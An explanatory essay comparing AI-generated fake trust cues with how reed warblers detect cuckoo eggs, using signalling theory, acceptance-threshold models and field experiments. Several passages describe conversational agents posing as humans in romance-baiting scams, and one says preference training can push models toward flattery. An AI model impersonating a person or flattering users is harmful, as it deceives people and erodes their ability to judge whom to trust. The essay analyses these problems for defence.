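# Counterfeit trust signals from conversational AI, compared with host-parasite recognition in nature

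## Recognising a trustworthy partner, and faking one

People can rarely check whether a stranger is honest, so they go by what they can observe, such as fluent writing, warm and attentive replies, and a familiar manner. Until recently, a cheat needed time and skill to produce these signs, usually for one victim at a time. Conversational agents, programs that hold a dialogue by text or voice, now produce them in seconds at almost no cost. The agents discussed here run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. An honest assistant and an impostor can use the same model and write in the same friendly way.

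Biologists have studied a similar problem in birds for decades. *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses* (Thorogood and Davies, 2013) defines brood parasites as birds that lay their eggs in the nests of other species, which then raise the young. About 1% of bird species reproduce only this way, according to Knowable Magazine's *Are you my baby?*, and the habit has evolved at least seven separate times. The host must tell its own eggs from the parasite's, some of which look very similar.

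### A cuckoo's egg and a stranger's message

The common cuckoo often lays its eggs in the nests of the reed warbler, a small bird that breeds in reed beds. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) describes the process. The female cuckoo comes in the late afternoon, during the warbler's laying period. She removes one egg, lays one of her own and leaves, all in under ten seconds. Her egg needs about a day less incubation than the warbler's eggs, so it hatches first. When the chick is a few hours old and still blind, it pushes the remaining eggs out of the nest. The warblers feed it for about 20 days in the nest and for two weeks after it leaves. A pair that keeps the cuckoo's egg therefore loses its whole brood.

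Warblers defend themselves by learning what their own eggs look like and throwing out any that differ, and cuckoos have evolved matching eggs in response. Each female cuckoo tends to favour one host species, and those whose hosts reject odd eggs lay fairly good copies, while those that use the dunnock, which rejects nothing, lay a brown spotted egg among its plain blue ones. The hosts' behaviour also looks like a response to cuckoos. Davies points out that birds cuckoos cannot use, because they nest in holes or feed their chicks on seeds, show little or no rejection of odd eggs. Biologists call this mutual adaptation coevolution, or an arms race.

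A warbler looking at four similar eggs can judge which are its own only by their size, background colour and spotting. If it throws out the egg that looks a little wrong, that egg may be its own. Davies reports that hosts faced with a good copy sometimes throw out their own eggs and keep the cuckoo's.

Schock's *Relationship Investment Scams*, a warning to investors from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, gives the example of a text from an unknown number: "Hi Alex – is this still your number?" The sender may have an old number for Alex, or may be starting a fraud. If it is a fraud, anyone who replies to point out the mistake will probably get an apology, then more friendly conversation, and eventually some financial advice, according to the New Hampshire Banking Department's *FTC issues consumer alert regarding "Hi, how are you?" text message scams* (2024).

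In romance-baiting, a scammer builds affection or friendship over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from the criminal compounds in Southeast Asia that run these schemes, and list the "wrong number" text among the usual openers. The first few messages need not differ from an honest stranger's. The recipient cannot see the sender's intention, just as the warbler cannot see parentage, so both have to decide from appearances.

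### Terms

Donath (2011), in *Signals, cues and meaning*, uses "cue" for anything people can perceive and use to infer something they cannot perceive. A signal is a cue that evolved, or that someone produces, to change what the receiver believes or does. The carbon dioxide in human breath is a cue for mosquitoes but not a signal, because people do not breathe out to inform them. Biologists often use "cue" more narrowly. *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* (Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen, 2018) defines a cue as a trait that did not evolve to convey information, which excludes signals. The wider sense is more useful for conversation, where the same feature may or may not be a signal. A quick reply was evidence of interest long before anyone replied quickly to seem interested. In this wider sense, a trust cue is any observable feature that a person uses to judge whether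 a partner is trustworthy.

The remaining terms come from biology, and each has a counterpart in conversation.

| Term | In the nest | In a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Host: gives care, money or attention and can be exploited for it | The reed warbler | The person who receives the message |
| Parasite: gains at the host's expense | The cuckoo | Usually the operator, meaning whoever runs the agent |
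| Mimic: resembles a genuine partner | The cuckoo's egg | The agent posing as a person |
| False acceptance: treating a mimic as genuine | Keeping the cuckoo's egg | Trusting the impostor |
| False rejection: treating a genuine partner as a mimic | Throwing out its own egg | Turning away an honest stranger |

Mimicry also needs something to copy. *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication* (Cope and McBurney, 2024) gives the standard description, in which a mimic fools a perceiver by taking on the features of a model. Some spiders, for instance, attract male moths by imitating the scent of female moths. The text message imitates an ordinary person who got a number wrong, and it works only because such people exist.

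A warbler that becomes more suspicious will keep fewer cuckoo eggs but lose more of its own, unless it also gets better at telling them apart. Other defences have the same drawback. Reed warblers mob adult cuckoos near the nest, which makes parasitism less likely, but Thorogood and Davies note that cuckoos look like hawks and that a warbler that flies close to a hawk by mistake is in danger. People face a similar trade-off. Most people lose little by ignoring every text from an unknown number, but a shopkeeper or someone on a dating site who ignored every stranger would have no reason to be there. The right amount of suspicion depends on how common impostors are and on how much harm comes from trusting an impostor or rejecting an honest partner, and biologists have expressed this relation as a formula.

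### Why the cost of faking matters

Some signals stay informative even though cheats would benefit from copying them. Donath explains that a signal is reliable when it is worth producing truthfully but not worth faking. Lifting a 200-pound weight is a reliable signal of strength because a weak person cannot do it. A wedding ring is a less reliable signal of marriage because anyone can buy one, and some single people wear them to avoid unwanted attention.

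Przepiorka and Diekmann, in *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness*, put the idea into a small game. One player decides whether to trust another. A trustworthy partner wants a long relationship and earns R from each exchange, with probability δ that there will be another, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A cheat takes a larger sum T once and the relationship ends. Either of them gets P if the first player refuses to trust. Suppose that a partner can send a signal at cost c before the decision. The signal separates the two types when

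T − P < c < R/(1 − δ) − P.

The left-hand side is what a cheat gains by winning trust, and the right-hand side is what an honest partner gains. If, for illustration, P is 0, T is 100, R is 40 and δ is 0.8, the honest partner expects to gain 200 from being trusted and the cheat expects to gain 100. A signal that takes 150 from the sender's payoff is therefore worth sending only for the honest partner. If a new tool reduces that loss to 1, both will send the signal and the receiver can't use it to tell them apart.

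In this game the signal costs everyone the same and the gains differ, but in other cases the cost differs. For example, a dealer can afford to give a three-year guarantee on a good used car, because they expect few claims, but not on one they know is bad.

Costly signals are less useful where most partners are already honest. When Przepiorka and Diekmann ran the game in laboratories in the United Kingdom, Russia and Switzerland, the chance to signal did not raise overall trust, and under some conditions reduced it. They attribute this to the many players who behaved decently despite a short-term incentive to cheat.

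Honest signals don't have to burden the sender. The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed roughly the opposite in 1975 with his handicap principle. In the famous example, a peacock's tail is believable because it is a burden. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, call the idea erroneous. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, support that view with a mathematical proof that the burden on honest senders has no effect on whether honesty is stable. That burden can be zero, or the signal can even benefit the sender. Honesty depends on the burden a cheat would have to bear. Biernaskie and colleagues are more sympathetic to costly-signalling theory, but in their model too an honest signal can place almost no burden on the sender if faking it is burdensome enough.

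The same point applies to people. An old friend can easily mention a holiday you took together, but a stranger would have to do research first. The test of any trust cue is therefore how hard it is for an impostor to fake. A signal that takes little effort can still persist if both sides want the same outcome or if other people punish liars. Donath counts such social penalties among the burdens of sending a false signal. An anonymous sender in another country has little to fear from them.

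Job applications show what happens when faking gets easier. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for small tasks with a short written proposal. They measured how closely each proposal fitted the job advertised, and used click data to see how long the worker had spent on it. Before language models came into wide use, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it took effort and workers who made that effort were more likely to finish the job.

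In April 2023 the website introduced a tool that writes the proposal. Among proposals written with it, workers put less effort into the more closely tailored ones. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would complete the job, and employers became much less willing to pay for it. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined more than five million applications on the same website and found that the correlation between tailoring and getting an employer's reply fell by 52% after the tool arrived. The correlation also weakened for letters written without the tool. Employers could not tell the two kinds apart, so workers who still wrote their own lost much of the benefit of tailoring. Employers relied more on reputation scores from past jobs, which are harder to fake and which newcomers lack.

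How much damage this did is less clear. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which written proposals carry no information, and employers in it hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues examined actual outcomes over the following months and found no change in total hiring, wages or job completion, though they call that result preliminary. Both findings can be right, because total hiring can stay the same while different people get the work.

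### How language models come to sound friendly

A language model's pleasant manner comes from its training. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, which includes fiction, conversations and people comforting one another. The resulting model is fluent but, as Gressel and colleagues note, poorly suited to conversation. Developers then train it on examples of good dialogue. They commonly also ask people to compare alternative replies, and adjust the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. People tend to prefer replies that are clear, polite and attentive, and often ones that agree with them, so this training moves the model towards such replies and can push it as far as flattery. Finally, whoever deploys the model writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that sets its role and tone.

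Operators with very different aims can use the same abilities. One trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues about playing a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry and "longed for love." The compound trained its workers at length for this and gave them scripts to copy. A system prompt could describe the same character in a few lines. Warmth in a model's reply is therefore very weak evidence about the intentions of the person behind it, whereas a long, attentive letter from a person at least showed that someone had spent time on it.

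### Agents that pose as people, and machines that people know to be machines

An agent that poses as a human being is the closer match to the cuckoo's egg. The person it writes to holds a false belief about what it is and would probably act differently if they knew the truth, and the operator gains. In romance-baiting, the operator is a crime syndicate. The distinction between mimic and parasite was useful there even before automation, because the syndicate profits while many of the people typing the messages are trafficking victims working under threat. The operator need not be a criminal, though. A firm that lets customers believe its chatbot is an employee saves on wages, and the customers may or may not be worse off.

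In the other case, a person knows that the partner is a machine and trusts it anyway, as one trusts a sympathetic friend. The person may credit it with concern, loyalty or knowledge that it does not have. It is also harder to say who gains. The user may get good advice or some comfort, and the company gets subscriptions, attention and personal data. If the exchange is fair, neither is a parasite, but people disagree about how often it is fair.

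Birds offer a loose parallel to this. A young cuckoo has a much brighter, redder mouth than a host's own nestlings. Yet Davies reports that even hosts that throw out odd eggs never reject the cuckoo chick, and keep feeding it until it is six times their own weight. The chick's begging keeps the food coming even though any visual disguise has gone. But nothing suggests that the host knows what it is feeding, whereas the chatbot user knows their partner is a machine. So telling people that they are talking to a machine can remove the false belief that a posing agent depends on, but it gives no new information to someone who already knew.

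Whether biology can help with either case depends on which cues people rely on when they decide to trust, how easily an agent or its operator can copy those cues, and whether the defences that work for hosts predict defences that would work for people. The last is the most doubtful, because the warbler's defences evolved over many generations, whereas people have had only a few years with these agents but can ask a bank, a phone company or a relative to check.

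## A model of when to reject a possible impostor

In 1989 the biologist Kern Reeve published a set of models of how an animal should treat others that may not be what they seem. For example, a wasp guarding its nest has to admit nestmates and keep out strangers that resemble them. Scharf, Suarez and colleagues, including Reeve, distinguish six versions in their review *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models* (2020). In the "guard" versions, partners come to the animal and it accepts or rejects each one, much as a person does with unexpected text messages. In the "search" versions, the animal looks for a mate, which is closer to using a dating site.

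Reeve wrote about members of a single species. Liebert and Starks (2004), in *The action component of recognition systems*, extended the model to encounters between species and between living and non-living things. Rodriguez-Girones and Lotem (1999), in *How to detect a cuckoo egg*, built a version for birds that find a strange egg in the nest. The model applies to any host that uses a cue to tell apart two kinds of partner that look alike.

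### Two errors and one threshold

A host compares an egg with an internal standard, such as a warbler's memory of its own eggs, and rejects it if the difference exceeds an acceptance threshold. In *Signal detection and optimal acceptance thresholds in avian brood parasite–host systems*, Ruiz-Raya and Soler (2020) describe this with two overlapping curves. One curve shows how far the host's own eggs differ from the standard. Most differ little, but a few look odd. The other shows the same for the parasite's eggs, which differ more on average, though the best copies hardly differ at all. Because the curves overlap, any threshold will lead the host to reject some of its own eggs or accept some of the parasite's, and usually both. Moving the threshold to reduce one error increases the other.

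The distance between the peaks of the humps, measured in standard deviations, is the discriminability, d′. People often confuse it with the threshold. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives the example of two people who study some faces and then try to pick them out from new ones. One recognises 84% of the old faces and mistakes 16% of the new ones for old. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but also mistakes half of the new ones for old. The first person scores 84% overall and the second 74%, yet both have a d′ of 2. Their memories are equally good, but the second person is readier to answer "old". Similarly, someone who falls for more scams than a neighbour may be just as able to tell scams from honest offers, but more willing to trust strangers.

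### The rule for rejecting

Let p be the prevalence, the share of partners who are mimics. Let B be the loss from accepting a mimic and C the loss from rejecting a genuine partner. The host sees a cue value x, which here measures how suspicious the partner looks. Mimics show that value with relative frequency m(x) and genuine partners with relative frequency g(x).

Among all the partners who look like this one, mimics and genuine partners occur in the proportion p·m(x) to (1 − p)·g(x). Accepting them all would therefore cost an amount proportional to p·m(x)·B, and rejecting them all an amount proportional to (1 − p)·g(x)·C. The host should reject when accepting costs more, that is, when

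m(x)/g(x) > (1 − p)C/(pB).

The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio. If it is 5, mimics have the observed appearance five times as often as genuine partners do. The right-hand side, usually written β, contains everything the host could know before it looked. Rejecting a partner can be justified even where mimics are rare if the evidence is strong, and weak evidence is enough where they are common or dangerous.

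Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, assign a payoff to each of the four combinations of partner and response. B is then the payoff for rejecting a mimic minus the payoff for accepting it, and C is the payoff for accepting a genuine partner minus the payoff for rejecting it. Using separate payoffs matters when even a correct rejection causes a loss. A reed warbler that throws out a cuckoo's egg breaks 0.3 of its own eggs on average, so it saves less than a full brood.

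To turn the rule into a threshold, suppose that the cue follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution for both kinds of partner, with the same spread. Measure x in standard deviations from the average genuine partner, so that the average mimic sits at d′. The likelihood ratio is then exp(d′x − d′²/2). Setting this equal to β and taking logarithms gives the best threshold:

x* = ln(β)/d′ + d′/2.

If β is 1, the threshold lies halfway between the two averages. If β is above 1, because mimics are rare or do little harm, the threshold moves up and the host becomes more trusting. If β is below 1, the threshold moves down. Because d′ is in the denominator, this shift grows as mimics improve, so the host should rely more on what it already knew when the cue is less informative.

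At d′ = 0, mimics and genuine partners look identical, so the likelihood ratio is always 1 and looking provides no useful information. The best policy is then to reject everyone if p is greater than C/(B + C), and no one otherwise.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that trusting an impostor costs $10,000 and turning away an honest stranger costs $50 in lost business or company. If the cue is useless, the best policy switches from accepting everyone to rejecting everyone when impostors make up 50/10,050 of strangers, or about 0.5% (one in 201). The table shows the best threshold at impostor rates below and above that point, for a fairly good cue (d′ = 2) and a poor one (d′ = 0.5).

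| Prevalence | d′ | Best threshold x* | Genuine partners rejected | Mimics caught | Average loss per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 0.65 | 26% | 91% | $22 |
| 1% | 0.5 | −1.16 | 88% | 95% | $48 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 1.80 | 3.6% | 58% | $6 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 3.47 | 0.03% | 0.15% | $10 |

At a prevalence of 1%, better mimicry makes the host reject nearly everybody. It catches slightly more mimics than before, but only because it also turns away 88% of honest strangers. At 0.1%, the same improvement makes the host accept nearly everybody, and the share of mimics caught falls from 58% to almost nothing. In both cases the host has nearly stopped using the cue. At 1%, using the poor cue saves the host little more than a dollar per encounter compared with rejecting everyone, and at 0.1% it saves less than a cent compared with accepting everyone.

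So the same advance in mimicry can lead to universal suspicion in one setting and universal trust in another, and both can be sensible. People who keep trusting strangers may have noticed how good the fakes are, yet be right that fakes are too rare to justify refusing everyone. Hanley, Grim and colleagues (2017) similarly argue in *Egg discrimination along a gradient of natural variation in eggshell coloration* that a host bird's threshold can move "infinitely far" with the risk it perceives, so a bird that keeps an odd egg may still see the difference.

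Lindholm (1999), in *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism*, did a similar calculation for real nests, counting in eggs instead of dollars. Her "accepter" keeps every egg, so it loses the whole brood whenever a cuckoo visits. Her "rejecter" throws out 19% of well-matched cuckoo eggs, but also throws out one of its own eggs in some fraction e of nests that no cuckoo has visited. With a clutch of four, a rejecter that succeeds is left with 4 − 1 − 0.3 = 2.7 eggs, because the cuckoo removed one and the warbler breaks 0.3 on average. The two strategies do equally well when

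e = p × 0.19 × 2.7/(1 − p).

If cuckoos parasitise 1% of nests, e is 0.0052, so a warbler that makes this mistake in more than about one nest in 190 would do better to keep every egg. At Wicken Fen in England, where Lindholm put parasitism at 9% of nests, the same formula gives a limit of about one nest in 20. Field estimates suggest that rejecting a well-matched egg begins to benefit the host only when cuckoos parasitise 19–41% of nests. That threshold is far above the 0.5% in the dollar example, where a false acceptance costs 200 times as much as a false rejection.

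Scharf and colleagues found 361 papers that cite Reeve's original article, 45 of which drew a hypothesis directly from it. The results agreed with the model's prediction in 79.5% of those cases, agreed partly in 11.4% and disagreed in 9.1%. This evidence is encouraging but weaker than it sounds, because researchers who cite a model are perhaps more likely to work where it applies, most of these tests used the simplest guard version, and the review is not a formal meta-analysis. Still, individual cases show thresholds responding to different parts of the formula. Honeybees let more strangers into the hive when nectar is plentiful and robbery does less harm, which corresponds to a lower B. Male swordtail fish do not attack males that look like females when real females are common and such mimics are rare, which corresponds to a lower p.

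Two of the exceptions, studies of a songbird and a stingless bee, found that one kind of error rose without the expected fall in the other. In a third, paper wasps living with a parasitic wasp made more errors of both kinds. A lower d′ can increase both kinds of error, but moving the threshold alone cannot. Scharf and colleagues suggest that the parasite may interfere with its hosts' ability to discriminate.

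People may follow the rule less closely than bees do. Lynn and colleagues report that people do not easily adjust their threshold to match varying payoffs in laboratory tasks. People also tend to overestimate the chance of rare events and underestimate that of common ones. The formula gives the threshold that would serve a person best on average, which may be far from the one they use.

### When impostors become commoner

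The example treats prevalence as fixed, but successful impostors tend to multiply. A cuckoo raised by reed warblers may lay her own eggs in reed warblers' nests, and a profitable scam attracts imitators. As prevalence rises, the host's best threshold for rejection falls.

With the same illustrative costs and a d′ of 0.5, a host facing a prevalence of 0.3% should reject 10% of genuine partners and 22% of mimics. At 0.5% the figures are about 40% and 60%, and at 1% they are 88% and 95%. A tenfold rise in prevalence, from 0.1% to 1%, moves a well-adjusted host from trusting almost everyone to trusting almost no one. Trust is less sensitive to prevalence when mimicry is poorer. With a d′ of 2, the same rise increases false rejections only from 3.6% to 26%.

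Growing suspicion should discourage impostors, but the prevalence at which they give up depends on the cost of an attempt. Suppose that the operator keeps whatever the victim loses. When 1% of strangers are impostors, about one attempt in 20 succeeds, so an attempt brings in about $490 on average. An operator who pays a skilled liar $500 per attempt would give up at about that point. At 2%, an attempt brings in only $11 on average, which is still worthwhile if a program can make it for a few cents. By then the host's best policy rejects 99.5% of honest strangers. Cheap attempts do damage even if they are no more convincing than expensive ones, because they let the number of impostors keep growing long after most people have stopped answering. Honest strangers may also give up when nobody replies, which raises the prevalence of impostors among the strangers who remain.

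The two sides may not settle at a steady level. If hosts adjust slowly, impostors can keep increasing past the point where attempts are worthwhile, then decline, then return once hosts have relaxed.

### Unequal stakes and rare enemies

The threshold formula takes d′ as given, but in an arms race both sides try to change it. In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), Dawkins and Krebs suggested that the side under stronger selection may out-evolve the other. They called this the life–dinner principle. When a fox chases a rabbit, the rabbit runs for its life and the fox only for its dinner, so one might expect rabbits to improve faster.

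Between parasites and hosts, the principle often favours the parasite. According to the website Frozen Evolution, a parasite that loses the contest usually dies, while a host that loses generally suffers only some reduction in fitness. A cuckoo dies if its egg is rejected, but the warblers it would have exploited may breed again. In a scam, the stakes of a single encounter are reversed. A scammer who fails has wasted only a few messages, while a victim may lose their savings, so on this argument alone people should be well ahead of scammers.

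The rare-enemy effect explains why people may be poorly prepared for impostors. Dawkins proposed in 1982 that if a predator is rare compared with its prey, most prey never meet it, so evolution does little to prepare them for it. The predator, however, must deal with prey every time it eats. Similarly, most people meet a well-prepared impostor only occasionally and have many other things to think about, while a scam operator works on deceiving people every day.

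McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, tested the two principles against each other mathematically. Each predator makes a attacks per unit of time, of which a proportion s succeed. Predators die of starvation at a rate v/(as), so v measures how badly they suffer from failed hunts. Both species also die of other causes, at rates that depend on the species. Selection to win encounters is stronger on the prey only if

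v < (as)² × (predators/prey) × (predators' other deaths/prey's other deaths),

where the first bracketed ratio compares numbers of animals and the second compares death rates. A small v means that a missed dinner matters little, so the life–dinner principle does appear in the formula. But so does the ratio of predators to prey. If prey outnumber predators by a hundred to one instead of ten to one, v must be ten times smaller for the prey to remain under stronger selection. McLean and colleagues conclude that rarity easily outweighs unequal stakes.

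In a second model, both species could evolve their running speed. Where prey greatly outnumbered predators, the predators could end up winning nearly every chase, but the prey never ended up escaping nearly every chase. Predators that almost always fail are under strong pressure to improve, while prey that lose nearly every encounter may be under little pressure if encounters are rare enough.

These models describe predators and assume that population sizes are fixed and that running faster has no disadvantage. McLean and colleagues only suggest that similar reasoning should apply to parasites and mimics. Among people, skilled impostors are a rare enemy for individuals, but a bank with a million customers meets them daily, so it has both the practice and the incentive to get better at spotting them.

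A host's own effort may also count for less than one would expect. Sheehan and Reeve (2020), in *Evolutionarily stable investments in recognition systems explain patterns of discrimination failure*, model a contest between three parties: the host, the mimic and the genuine partner, who also gains from being recognised. Each can spend effort on the outcome, and the chance of correct recognition depends on how much the host and the genuine partner spend together compared with the mimic. When all three find it worth making some effort, that chance settles at

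G/(G + M),

where G is what the genuine partner gains from being recognised and M is what the mimic gains from confusion. The host's stake does not appear. A host with more to lose does try harder, but the genuine partner then reduces its own effort by exactly the same amount.

The exact cancellation depends on the model's assumptions about costs and is unlikely to hold precisely between a customer and a bank. The general point seems more robust. Someone who texted the wrong number has almost nothing to gain from proving it, while a scammer may gain thousands of dollars by seeming to prove it. Recognition should therefore be poor there, however much the recipient cares. It should be better where honest partners have a lot to gain from proving who they are, as a bank does.

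### What the model leaves out

The basic model assumes that the host observes one cue without any effort and then decides. In practice, a host can often spend time or effort on a closer check. In the dollar example, a check that raised d′ from 0.5 to 2 would save about $27 per encounter at a prevalence of 1%, but only $4 at 0.1%. If the check cost $10 in time and trouble, it would be worth applying to every stranger at the higher prevalence but not at the lower one. This is another reason rare impostors go undetected. Checking only the strangers who look doubtful would cost less, but with a d′ of 0.5 nearly all strangers look doubtful.

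Repeated encounters also change the calculation. If each message gave independent evidence with a d′ of 0.5, n messages together would have a d′ of 0.5 × √n, and 16 would be as informative as a single cue with a d′ of 2. But a conversational agent writes all its messages with the same skill, so the sixteenth friendly reply adds much less than the first. The loss B also grows as a relationship develops. Answering a stranger's first text risks little, and a person can still withdraw before sending any money, so it would be reasonable to start with a permissive threshold and tighten it when the partner asks for something. Romance-baiting scammers exploit this delay, because by the time they make the request, the victim no longer counts them among the strangers to whom the original prevalence applied.

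To use the formula, the host must also know p, and it rarely does. In the example with d′ = 2, a person who believes that 0.1% of strangers are impostors when the true figure is 1% loses about $44 per encounter instead of $22. The opposite mistake raises the loss from $6 to about $14. Reed warblers also cannot predict from one year to the next how many cuckoos they will face, because cuckoo colonies can die out quickly. When Lindholm simulated colonies founded by a single female, half of them died out within five years.

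Obvious fakes may make hosts more alert to better ones. In an experiment described by Ruiz-Raya and Soler, great reed warblers that had recently found an obviously foreign egg in the nest became more likely to throw out a good copy. Scharf and colleagues suggest that animals may continually update their estimate of the risk, and list this among the extensions the theory still needs.

Some of the model's simplifications concern the cue. Wixted notes that real data often depart from the assumption of equal spread. The simple formula for x* then no longer holds, although the likelihood-ratio rule does. A single scale of "suspiciousness" may also misdescribe what hosts respond to. Hanley and colleagues put painted eggs in the nests of American robins, which lay blue-green eggs. The robins rejected about 78% of eggs that were browner than their own and fewer than 1% of those that were more blue-green,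 even when the total difference in colour was similar. A host with a rule like this can have a high d′ for familiar parasites but a d′ near zero for a new kind that differs in an unexpected direction.

Finally, average losses do not capture everything people care about. Losing $10,000 is an annoyance to some people and a catastrophe to others, and a person who dreads a large loss may reasonably be more suspicious than the formula implies. For this reason, Lynn and colleagues propose replacing the payoffs with subjective values.

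### Four things a defence can change

The formula has only four quantities, so any defence must change at least one of them. It can make impostors rarer (p), make them easier to distinguish (d′), limit the harm they do once trusted (B), or reduce the harm of turning away an honest partner (C). The next table starts from the example's worst case (1% prevalence, a d′ of 0.5 and an average loss of $48) and changes one quantity at a time, with the host adopting the best new threshold after each change. The sizes of the changes are arbitrary and don't reflect how hard each would be to achieve.

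| Change | Genuine partners rejected | Average loss per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| p falls from 1% to 0.1% | 0.03% | $10 |
| d′ rises from 0.5 to 2 | 26% | $22 |
| B falls from $10,000 to $1,000 | 0.03% | $10 |
| C falls from $50 to $5 | Nearly 100% | $5 |

Making impostors ten times rarer has almost the same effect as making them ten times less harmful, because when impostors are rare the threshold depends on little more than the product of p and B. Either change lets the host go back to trusting nearly everyone. For instance, a daily limit on how much money can leave an account would reduce B however convincing the impostor was. It might also reduce p, since impostors would have less to gain.

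Reducing C lowers the loss because rejecting an honest partner then does less harm. The host rejects almost everybody at first, but honest partners lose little if they can easily try again by another route. A person who hangs up on every unexpected call from "the bank" and then rings the number printed on their card loses a few minutes when the call was genuine. The second route has to be one that an impostor can't use as easily as the first, so ringing back a number that the caller supplied doesn't help.

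## Field experiments on birds that reject foreign eggs

If the threshold model is right, hosts should keep doubtful eggs where parasites are rare and reject more of them where parasites are common. Biologists can test this by putting a foreign egg in a nest and recording what the owner does with it. Naturalists were already doing this in the early nineteenth century, according to *Relationships between egg-recognition and egg-ejection in a grasp-ejector species* (Soler, Ruiz-Raya and colleagues, 2017). Stephen Rothstein ran the first properly designed experiments in the 1970s.

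### The standard method

In *Constraints on egg discrimination and cuckoo–host co-evolution* (1995), Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi used Rothstein's method on great reed warblers, larger relatives of the reed warbler, in central Japan. While a female was laying, they replaced one of her eggs with a foreign one, much as a cuckoo does. The foreign egg was a real cuckoo egg, a painted clay model of one, or a warbler egg painted brown. They then checked the nest daily.

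They recorded a rejection if the egg disappeared while the bird went on incubating the others, if she buried it in nest material, or if she deserted the nest. Desertion counts as rejection because it is otherwise rare, with only 2 of 67 unparasitised nests deserted during incubation. A painted egg counted as accepted if it was still there after six days, while cuckoo eggs and models normally had to last until hatching. The results for real cuckoo eggs include nests where cuckoos had laid the eggs themselves.

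| Egg in the nest | Nests | Rejected | Average days to rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cuckoo egg | 78 | 61.5% | 3.7 |
| Clay model of a cuckoo egg | 35 | 74% | 2.8 |
| Warbler egg painted light brown | 70 | 78.5% | 2.1 |
| Warbler egg painted dark brown | 33 | 94% | 1.5 |

The more an egg differed from the warblers' own, the more of them rejected it and the sooner they did so. Nearly all could reject an egg that was different enough. So most of the birds that kept a cuckoo egg were able to reject eggs, but the cuckoo egg probably didn't differ enough from their own to reach their threshold for rejection.

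### When keeping a good copy pays

In 1996 Davies, Brooke and Kacelnik calculated from egg experiments that reed warblers should keep well-matched cuckoo eggs unless cuckoos parasitise more than 19–41% of nests, because the warblers sometimes throw out their own eggs by mistake. Davies gives the figures behind the 19% threshold.

A parasitised nest contains three warbler eggs and one cuckoo egg. If the warbler keeps all four, it will raise none of its own young. If it tries to reject the cuckoo egg, it picks the wrong egg 30% of the time and again raises none of its own. The other 70% of the time it removes the cuckoo egg but cracks an average of 0.5 of its own, which leaves 2.5. Trying to reject the cuckoo egg therefore saves an average of 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 warbler eggs.

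In an unparasitised nest, a warbler that rejects nothing keeps all four eggs. Davies and his colleagues assumed that a rejecter would again make a mistake 30% of the time, and such mistakes cost 1.2 eggs on average. That leaves about 3.6 eggs. Rejecting therefore gains 1.75 eggs if a cuckoo has visited and loses 0.4 if it hasn't, and the two balance when

p = 0.4/(0.4 + 1.75) = 19%.

This has the same form as the C/(B + C) rule for a useless cue. The same payoffs give the upper figure of 41% if a rejecter loses 1.2 eggs in every unparasitised nest instead of in 30% of them, since 1.2/(1.2 + 1.75) is 0.41.

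The range therefore depends heavily on how often a suspicious bird would mistakenly reject eggs from a clutch that contains no cuckoo egg, and nobody has measured this well. Even 30% may be too high an estimate. Lotem and colleagues estimated that great reed warblers mistakenly eject eggs from fewer than 14% of unparasitised nests. If reed warblers made mistakes in 14% of nests, the threshold would be about 9% by the same calculation.

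The warblers' behaviour fits the published range. Cuckoos parasitised 22% of nests at Davies's fenland sites in 1985, 9% in 1986, and about 6% across Britain. The warblers kept 97% of well-matched model eggs and 81% of real cuckoo eggs. If the threshold were 9%, however, they should have rejected those eggs in 1985.

### Evidence that thresholds move

Those figures would also fit a fixed habit of accepting good copies, so changes in behaviour when the risk changes are better evidence for the model. When Davies and Brooke placed a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, the warblers' rejection of well-matched eggs rose from 3% to 56%. Cuckoos sometimes visit a nest only to inspect it, which would explain why the warblers did not reject every time.

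Over longer periods, defences have weakened as cuckoos have become rarer. At Wicken Fen, Thorogood and Davies found that parasitism fell from 24% of nests in 1985 to 1% in 2012. The share of pairs that rejected poorly matched eggs fell from 61% to 11%, and the share that mobbed a model or stuffed cuckoo fell from 90% to 38%. The warblers responded to other nest enemies as before, so they had not become less defensive in general. Davies had already judged the early decline in defences too fast for genetic change, which suggests that individual birds adjust their defences to the local risk of parasitism.

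Lindholm also found, across four British sites, that reed warblers rejected fewer model eggs where parasitism was rarer. The sites lie within about 300 km of each other, and young reed warblers settle nearly 50 km from their birthplace on average, so the populations probably mix too much for large genetic differences. But she could not get warblers to reject more eggs at sites with little or no parasitism. Placing a stuffed cuckoo on the nest had no effect at two of these sites. At one, she also displayed a stuffed cuckoo in the reeds for several hours a day and played cuckoo calls, again without effect. She moved 35 warblers from Wicken Fen to a Welsh lake without cuckoos, but later found only two of their nests. Both pairs kept the model egg, but two nests are too few to support a conclusion.

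Where cuckoos are rare, one kind of evidence may not be enough to make birds reject an egg. Researchers tested this at Wicken Fen in 2013 and 2014, when cuckoos parasitised about 5% of nests. They showed 82 pairs of birds one wooden model at their own nest and another on a neighbour's territory. Either model, both or neither was a cuckoo, and the rest were parrots. The researchers played recorded alarm calls to draw each pair to the neighbour's territory. They then drew brown spots on one of each pair's eggs with a felt-tip pen and returned three days later.

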